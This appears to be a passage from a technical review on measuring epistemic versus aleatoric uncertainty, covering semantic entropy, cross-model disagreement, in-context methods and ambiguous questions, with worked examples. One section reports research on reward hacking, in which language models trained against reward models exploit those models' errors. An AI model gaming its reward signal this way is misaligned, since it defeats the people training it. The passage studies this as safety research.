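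Jain and Bates advise that practitioners who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more by training a bigger ensemble than by collecting more data, which suggests that much of the difference between runs does not track ignorance. A bigger ensemble makes the average forecast depend less on luck, but it uses the same evidence about pumps. If the runs average 0.9 when the true rate is 0.5, adding members only brings the forecast closer to 0.9. The spread between runs measures how much one network's forecast depends on its seed, but someone who uses the ensemble's average needs to know how far that average is from the truth.

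The theorem's conditions also exclude the most troubling cases. It requires the model class to contain the truth, which rules out shared errors from misspecification, and it requires the data to determine every parameter, which rules out the salt-water example. Resampling the fresh-water records would not help in that example, because every resampled dataset would still contain only fresh water. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both conditions look tenuous for deep networks.

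The defence is therefore strongest for inputs that resemble many training examples and for uses that need only a ranking. It gives much less reason to trust the size of an ensemble's estimate, or the ensemble's agreement about conditions absent from the training data.

### Checks that expose each failure

Repeated outcomes can reveal a shared error. Let p̂ be the ensemble's forecast, and let y₁ and y₂ be two independent outcomes for the same input, each 1 for failure and 0 for survival. Johnson and colleagues use the product (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂), which averages (p − p̂)², where p is the true probability. The noise in the two outcomes is independent, so it cancels on average and leaves only the forecast's squared error.

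If every member of an ensemble predicts a 0.9 chance of pump failure when the true rate is 0.5, the members' variance is zero, but pairs of outcomes still reveal the error. The product of the two prediction errors is 0.01 when both pumps fail, 0.81 when both survive, and −0.09 when only one fails. The first two cases each occur a quarter of the time and the third occurs half the time, so the average product is 0.16, the square of the ensemble's 0.4 error. About a hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish 0.16 from zero. Detecting smaller errors takes many more pairs, and Johnson and colleagues used a million to obtain tight bounds in their artificial problem.

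An analyst who has only one outcome per input can still compare forecasts with observed failure rates across groups of similar pumps. This exposes large errors that the predictors share, but it can't show how much the true rates differ within a group.

Training on many separate datasets, as Jiménez and colleagues did, shows how much variation an ensemble leaves out. It requires either a simulator or enough records to divide. If the records are divided, the resulting variance describes networks trained on about 12,000 taxi trips rather than 1.2 million. The check also can't detect a bias that all the networks share. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately for bias and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. Testing for bias is sound advice, but treating the estimate as a lower bound is not always safe, because an ensemble with large starting weights can overestimate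 epistemic uncertainty.

To find out whether the spread in predictions comes from the starting weights, an analyst can double their scale and train again. In Young's linear model, this would quadruple the variance away from the data without changing the fit to the records. Training at several network widths shows whether disagreement about unfamiliar inputs depends on the size of the network. If the disagreement changes greatly in either test, the uncertainty estimate reflects the engineer's choice of scale or width. If it stays stable, the estimate could still be too large or too small.

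Simulated problems with known answers provide a stricter test. An ensemble trained on many versions of the salt-water problem should give 0.368 nats, but Young's gave 0.00035. Young also proposes a statistical test of the claim that more data of the same kind can't reveal a hidden fact. If the claim holds, the true mutual information can't fall as records accumulate, so a significant fall refutes it. The test refuted the claim in all ten trials where the records could reveal the fact and in none of the ten where they could not. It requires exact calculation from a known set of candidate predictors, and an ensemble's disagreement can't replace that calculation.

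A simulation can also test whether a method separates noise from epistemic uncertainty. In the bearing example, quadrupling the noise variance while running 32 tests instead of 8 leaves the exact variance between lines at (1 + x²)/9. A method that separates the two should give four times the noise variance and the same epistemic variance. Changing the noise alone would not be a fair test, because the epistemic variance should then rise too.

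Ordinary calibration tests would not detect the collapse in Young's simulated problems. A network that always forecasts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated across them, so recalibrating it to match observed frequencies would not change its forecast.

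## Language models: varied answers and disagreeing models

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question many times. The variation may mean that the question has several good answers, or that the model lacks the one right answer. The table shows invented results for two questions, each asked ten times. The questions come from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025).

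| Question | Answers | Entropy of the answers | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is one component of the fire triangle (the three things a fire needs)? | heat 4, fuel 3, oxygen 3 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| Where in England was Judi Dench born? | Yorkshire 4, Lancashire 3, Surrey 3 | 1.09 | 0.92 |

The last column gives the extra log loss, in nats, from not knowing the true distribution. It treats the shares of the answers as the model's probabilities. For the birthplace, the true distribution puts all the probability on Yorkshire. For the fire triangle, Tomov and colleagues estimate it as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

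The two sets of answers are equally varied, but only the variation in the birthplace answers reflects epistemic uncertainty. Asking each question a thousand times instead of ten wouldn't reveal this difference, because every answer is drawn from the same predictor. More draws only give a more precise estimate of that predictor's forecast.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy is harder to measure for free text than for a yes-or-no outcome, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning:

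1. Ask the model the same question several times. Their main tests used ten answers.
2. Use a language model or a specialised classifier to judge, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other.
3. Put two answers in the same group if the implication holds in both directions.
4. Estimate the probability of each group from the probabilities the model gave to its texts or, if those are unavailable, from the group's share of the answers.
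5. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. The entropy over the exact texts is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing and so form one group.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using models from around 2023. They measured the probability that a wrong answer receives higher entropy than a right one. This averaged 0.790 for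 semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over exact texts.

They also adapted it to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, from which they extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They marked a claim as a likely confabulation when the average entropy over these answers was high, and this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

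The grouping in step 3 can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put the two dates in separate groups and reported uncertainty. A more basic limit is that semantic entropy is low when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is unsuited to consistent errors learned from the training data.

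*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common such errors can be. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025, and collected 50 answers per question. On 77% of the graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent but slightly more accurate overall (52% correct, against 48% for the largest model). Agreement predicted correctness in every condition, but weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

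The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more often but were no more accurate. The figures show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more reliable, but they don't give the error rate of current systems because they describe two older models on hard questions.

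Semantic entropy has both of these limits because it measures the spread of one model's forecast. In the entropy split, averaging this quantity over all plausible predictors would give the aleatoric term. The epistemic term requires comparing predictors, which can't be done with ten answers from one model. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues more broadly that most current methods measure a model's consistency with itself and cannot detect stable but incorrect answers.

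### Tests on questions with several answers

Tomov and colleagues explain why semantic entropy nevertheless works well on ordinary quiz questions. If a question has one right answer, the divergence in the first table is the negative log of the probability the model gives that answer. No answer about Dench's birthplace has a probability above 0.4, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats, whichever county is right. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error. The model can still be confidently wrong when entropy is low, but a model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes.

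The guarantee fails when a question has several right answers. The fire triangle answers, for example, have high entropy but almost no error. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's forecast alone can solve this problem, because the same forecast could match the true distribution of answers exactly or be far from it.

Testing the methods required questions with known answer distributions. Two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, supplied the questions, and how often each answer should occur was estimated by counting how often English Wikipedia states it. A program searched for passages containing both the answer and keywords from the question, and a model then checked that each passage stated the fact. This gave 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from other large text collections gave similar distributions for most questions.

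They tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of scores across the models. Each score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the larger true divergence gets the higher estimate. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Estimate | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA) | Several answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
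| Asking again with earlier answers in the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| A small network that reads the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse when questions had several answers. On the questions with the most varied true answers, many estimates even ranked the errors in reverse. The mutual information result matters most here because that estimate does compare predictors. The estimate in the second row is also related to Johnson and colleagues' method of predicting pairs of answers, but it lacks the training that calibrates those predictions.

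Two features of the test make these results less damaging than they look. The first is that it uses the Wikipedia distribution as the truth. Suppose a model answers the fire triangle question with "heat" 98% of the time and with "fuel" and "oxygen" 1% each. Its answers are always correct, but its divergence from the Wikipedia distribution is 1.91 nats, twice that of the model that doesn't know where Dench was born. Its entropy is only 0.11 nats, so semantic entropy is badly wrong by the test's standard. Such cases may explain some of the reversed rankings. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown models would approach the Wikipedia distribution even with unlimited data.

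The test also compares each estimate with the actual error on that question. Suppose three models are certain of heat, fuel and oxygen respectively. Their mutual information is 1.10 nats, but their average happens to be almost right. Tomov and colleagues treat this as a failure of mutual information. But someone with only these three predictors would not know that the answers are evenly divided, however accurate the average was. Mutual information is the error a forecaster should expect over all the plausible predictors, so even a perfect calculation would not rank every actual error correctly. A perfect calculation should still do better than 0.51, though, and three models from different companies are a poor substitute for a posterior.

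*MAQA* (2024), which introduced one of the datasets, provides evidence that does not depend on Wikipedia counts. It found that uncertainty scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when questions had several answers. The decline was larger for its own questions than for AmbigQA's, most of which have a single answer once the reader settles on a meaning.

### Comparing one model with others

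Training several large language models from scratch takes too much computation for most researchers. They can instead get varied answers by fine-tuning several copies of one model, adding random noise to its internal representations, or rewording the prompt. Grünefeld and colleagues' gradient method estimates the effect of small changes to the weights without producing any copies. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares existing models from different developers.

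Their method requires only the text of the answers. A similarity score measures how close two answers are in meaning. Let S be the average similarity among a model's own answers, and let C be the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

aleatoric estimate = 1 − S, epistemic estimate = S − C, and total = 1 − C.

The table works through three cases with four other models, using a similarity of 1 for the same answer and 0 for different ones.

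| Case | S | C | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the models answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" equally often | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The model always says Dench was born in Surrey, and one of the four others always agrees | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The model always answers "heat", and the others always answer "fuel" or "oxygen" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The comparison detects the confident mistake about Surrey, which semantic entropy would miss. In the last case it gives a false alarm, because each model consistently gives a different correct answer. Unlike mutual information, the epistemic estimate can be negative. If a model answers "Yorkshire" 60% of the time and "Surrey" 40%, S is 0.52. If the other models always answer "Yorkshire", C is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.52 − 0.6 = −0.08.

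Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including quiz questions, translation and summarisation. They compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, to keep the number of answers equal. They scored each estimate by the probability that a wrong answer received a higher value than a right one. The total scored higher on average than the aleatoric estimate in every task, by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts and by 0.13 on translation from German. For the larger GPT-4o, the score on short factual questions rose from 0.59 to 0.70, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.53 to 0.58.

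The comparison was most useful where self-consistency is weakest. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric estimates, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic estimates than right ones. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, a 2025 method by Xue and co-workers uses a second model only when the first model's answers vary moderately, so it would skip the confident errors that a second model is best placed to catch.

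The epistemic estimate alone was often worse than the aleatoric one, and the total was only modestly useful in practice. When the models declined to answer the most uncertain fifth of questions, accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on the fact-combining task and from 69.0% to 70.2% on quiz questions, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on questions about common misconceptions. The method helped least where many answers are acceptable, and the epistemic estimate was weakest on summarisation. Tomov and colleagues similarly found that mutual information among three models did well on questions with one right answer and poorly on the others.

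The gains also don't show that the method measures the first model's ignorance. A second model adds information about the answer, and Hamidieh and colleagues found larger gains on quiz questions when the comparison model was larger and more capable. Disagreement with a better-informed model is a good reason to distrust an answer, whatever plausible alternatives to the first model would have predicted.

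### Imaginary examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). A prompt might contain descriptions of twenty pumps, a record of which ones failed, and a question about a twenty-first. If the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's forecasts, and the other conditions of de Finetti's theorem hold, the model acts as if it had a distribution over predictors, though nobody can read that distribution from its weights.

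Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, avoid having to sample the plausible predictors directly. They add an imaginary example to the prompt, have the model sample an outcome for it, and measure how uncertain the model's prediction for the real question is. They average this uncertainty over the possible outcomes and try many imaginary examples to find the one that leaves the least.

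The entropy that remains after the imaginary example is an upper bound on the aleatoric term, which is the average entropy within predictors. This is because the example can give some information about which predictor is right, but never more than knowing the right predictor would. Subtracting the remaining entropy from the total therefore gives a lower bound on the epistemic term.

In case B, where the failure rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, the total is 0.693 nats and the exact epistemic term is 0.368.

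| Imaginary examples | Entropy that remains | Lower bound on the epistemic term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 |
| One pump of the same design | 0.471 | 0.222 | 0.146 |
| Two pumps of the same design | 0.408 | 0.285 | 0.083 |

The gap is the disagreement that would remain among the plausible predictors after the imaginary examples, so it depends on which examples are chosen. If the question is about a pump in salt water and the imaginary pump runs in fresh water, the outcome may be uninformative, in which case the lower bound is zero. A bound of zero is valid but useless, so the method searches for informative examples. Simulating a long sequence of outcomes, as in a martingale posterior, would require many more calls to the model.

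The argument assumes that the model behaves like a consistent Bayesian, but ordinary language models often don't. Their forecasts can change with the order of the examples, so Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples several times and average the results. The forecast should also stay the same after adding an imaginary example and averaging over its possible outcomes, so they reject any imaginary example that changes the forecast more than slightly.

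These conditions are necessary, but they don't ensure that the bound reflects real ignorance. Suppose a model is given records of a thousand pumps, half of which failed, but tends to copy any new outcome in its prompt. Its predicted probability of failure moves to 0.82 after an imaginary failure and to 0.18 after an imaginary survival. The average is still 0.5, and the method would report at least 0.222 nats of epistemic uncertainty, even though the records leave almost none. In tests on artificial data, Jayasekera and colleagues found that the estimates behaved much like those of a real Bayesian model. The epistemic estimates also helped detect unfamiliar inputs and choose actions on tasks with real text.

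### What should vary when models share their training

Models built from the same pretrained network share whatever that network learned or failed to learn. An early demonstration of this problem came from research on reward models, which score a language model's answers based on people's past choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, which can lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

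Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking. They pretrained several copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into reward models with several more seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data gave very different scores to the new kinds of answers that a language model produced when trained to maximize reward. Both kinds of ensemble worked better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked best.

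Suppose the pretraining seed contributes a variance of 4 to a reward model's score for an unusual answer, and the fine-tuning seed contributes a variance of 1. The scores from five reward models built on one pretrained network will have a variance of about 1, while those from five models built on separately pretrained networks will have a variance of about 5. The smaller variance does not include the error that the shared network introduces.

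Separate pretraining did not solve the problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that every member of the ensemble rewarded, so disagreement among the members could not reveal them. The members were pretrained with different seeds but on the same text, and all learned from the same human choices.

Later results suggest that even models from different companies share errors. In an exploratory check, Ding put the same questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models. The two smaller ones chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than one would expect from how often each model picks each option. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that comparing models can underestimate epistemic uncertainty if the models have similar pretraining data or designs. They therefore chose models from different developers, and argue that slightly altered copies of one model would agree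 too closely even when that model is wrong.

The right source of variation therefore depends on the suspected gap in knowledge. A developer who doubts that a few thousand human choices are enough to determine a reward model can test this by varying those choices. If the gap lies in what pretraining taught, the ensemble members need different pretraining. If the public text that everyone trains on contains a mistake, models trained on it may all repeat it, and checking an independent source will be more useful than adding another model. More variation isn't always better. A weak model disagrees with strong ones because it makes more errors, which is why Hamidieh and colleagues gave equal weight only to models of similar ability.

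### Uncertainty about what the question means

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia. A model that knows Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state might give each answer half the time. If every other well-informed model did the same, their forecasts would agree. The entropy split would then count all 0.693 nats as aleatoric, even though the user could remove the uncertainty by saying which Georgia they meant.

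In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue that this uncertainty is epistemic, although it doesn't concern the model's parameters. They adopt Lindley's view of an experiment as anything that provides information, and call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it. Such experiments include asking the user and searching for a document. The table shows the entropy, in nats, that remains after each experiment if the result is clear and correct.

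| Question | At first | After asking what the user means | After checking a reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Judi Dench's birthplace | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| One component of the fire triangle | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

A system given only the total entropy might refuse to answer any of the three questions. Given the rest of the table as well, it could ask the first user for clarification, look up the birthplace, and name any component of the fire triangle.

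The value of a clarification is the average amount by which it reduces the entropy of the answers. Hou and colleagues proposed a similar calculation in 2024, but called the result aleatoric because the ambiguity comes from the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that it makes little sense to call an uncertainty irreducible and then ask the user to reduce it. As with the pump's uninspected seal, the label depends on what counts as part of the input, in this case whether the user's reply is included. Either label is consistent with the example, but the calculation must include possible replies to show that asking would help.

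That calculation can fail if a model always picks one meaning. If it answers "Atlanta" every time, the entropy before clarification is zero, and asking appears to have no value. It is better to generate the possible clarifications, answer the question under each, and compute the initial entropy from the average of those answers. For Georgia, the average is half Tbilisi and half Atlanta, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, which falls to zero once the meaning is known.

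In 2023, Zhang and Choi used the entropy of this average to decide when a model should ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this score leaves out the subtraction, so it would also be high for the fire triangle, where no clarification helps. Even with the subtraction, the method works only if the model can generate the meaning the user has in mind. For example, a model that has never encountered the country of Georgia will not ask whether the user means the country.
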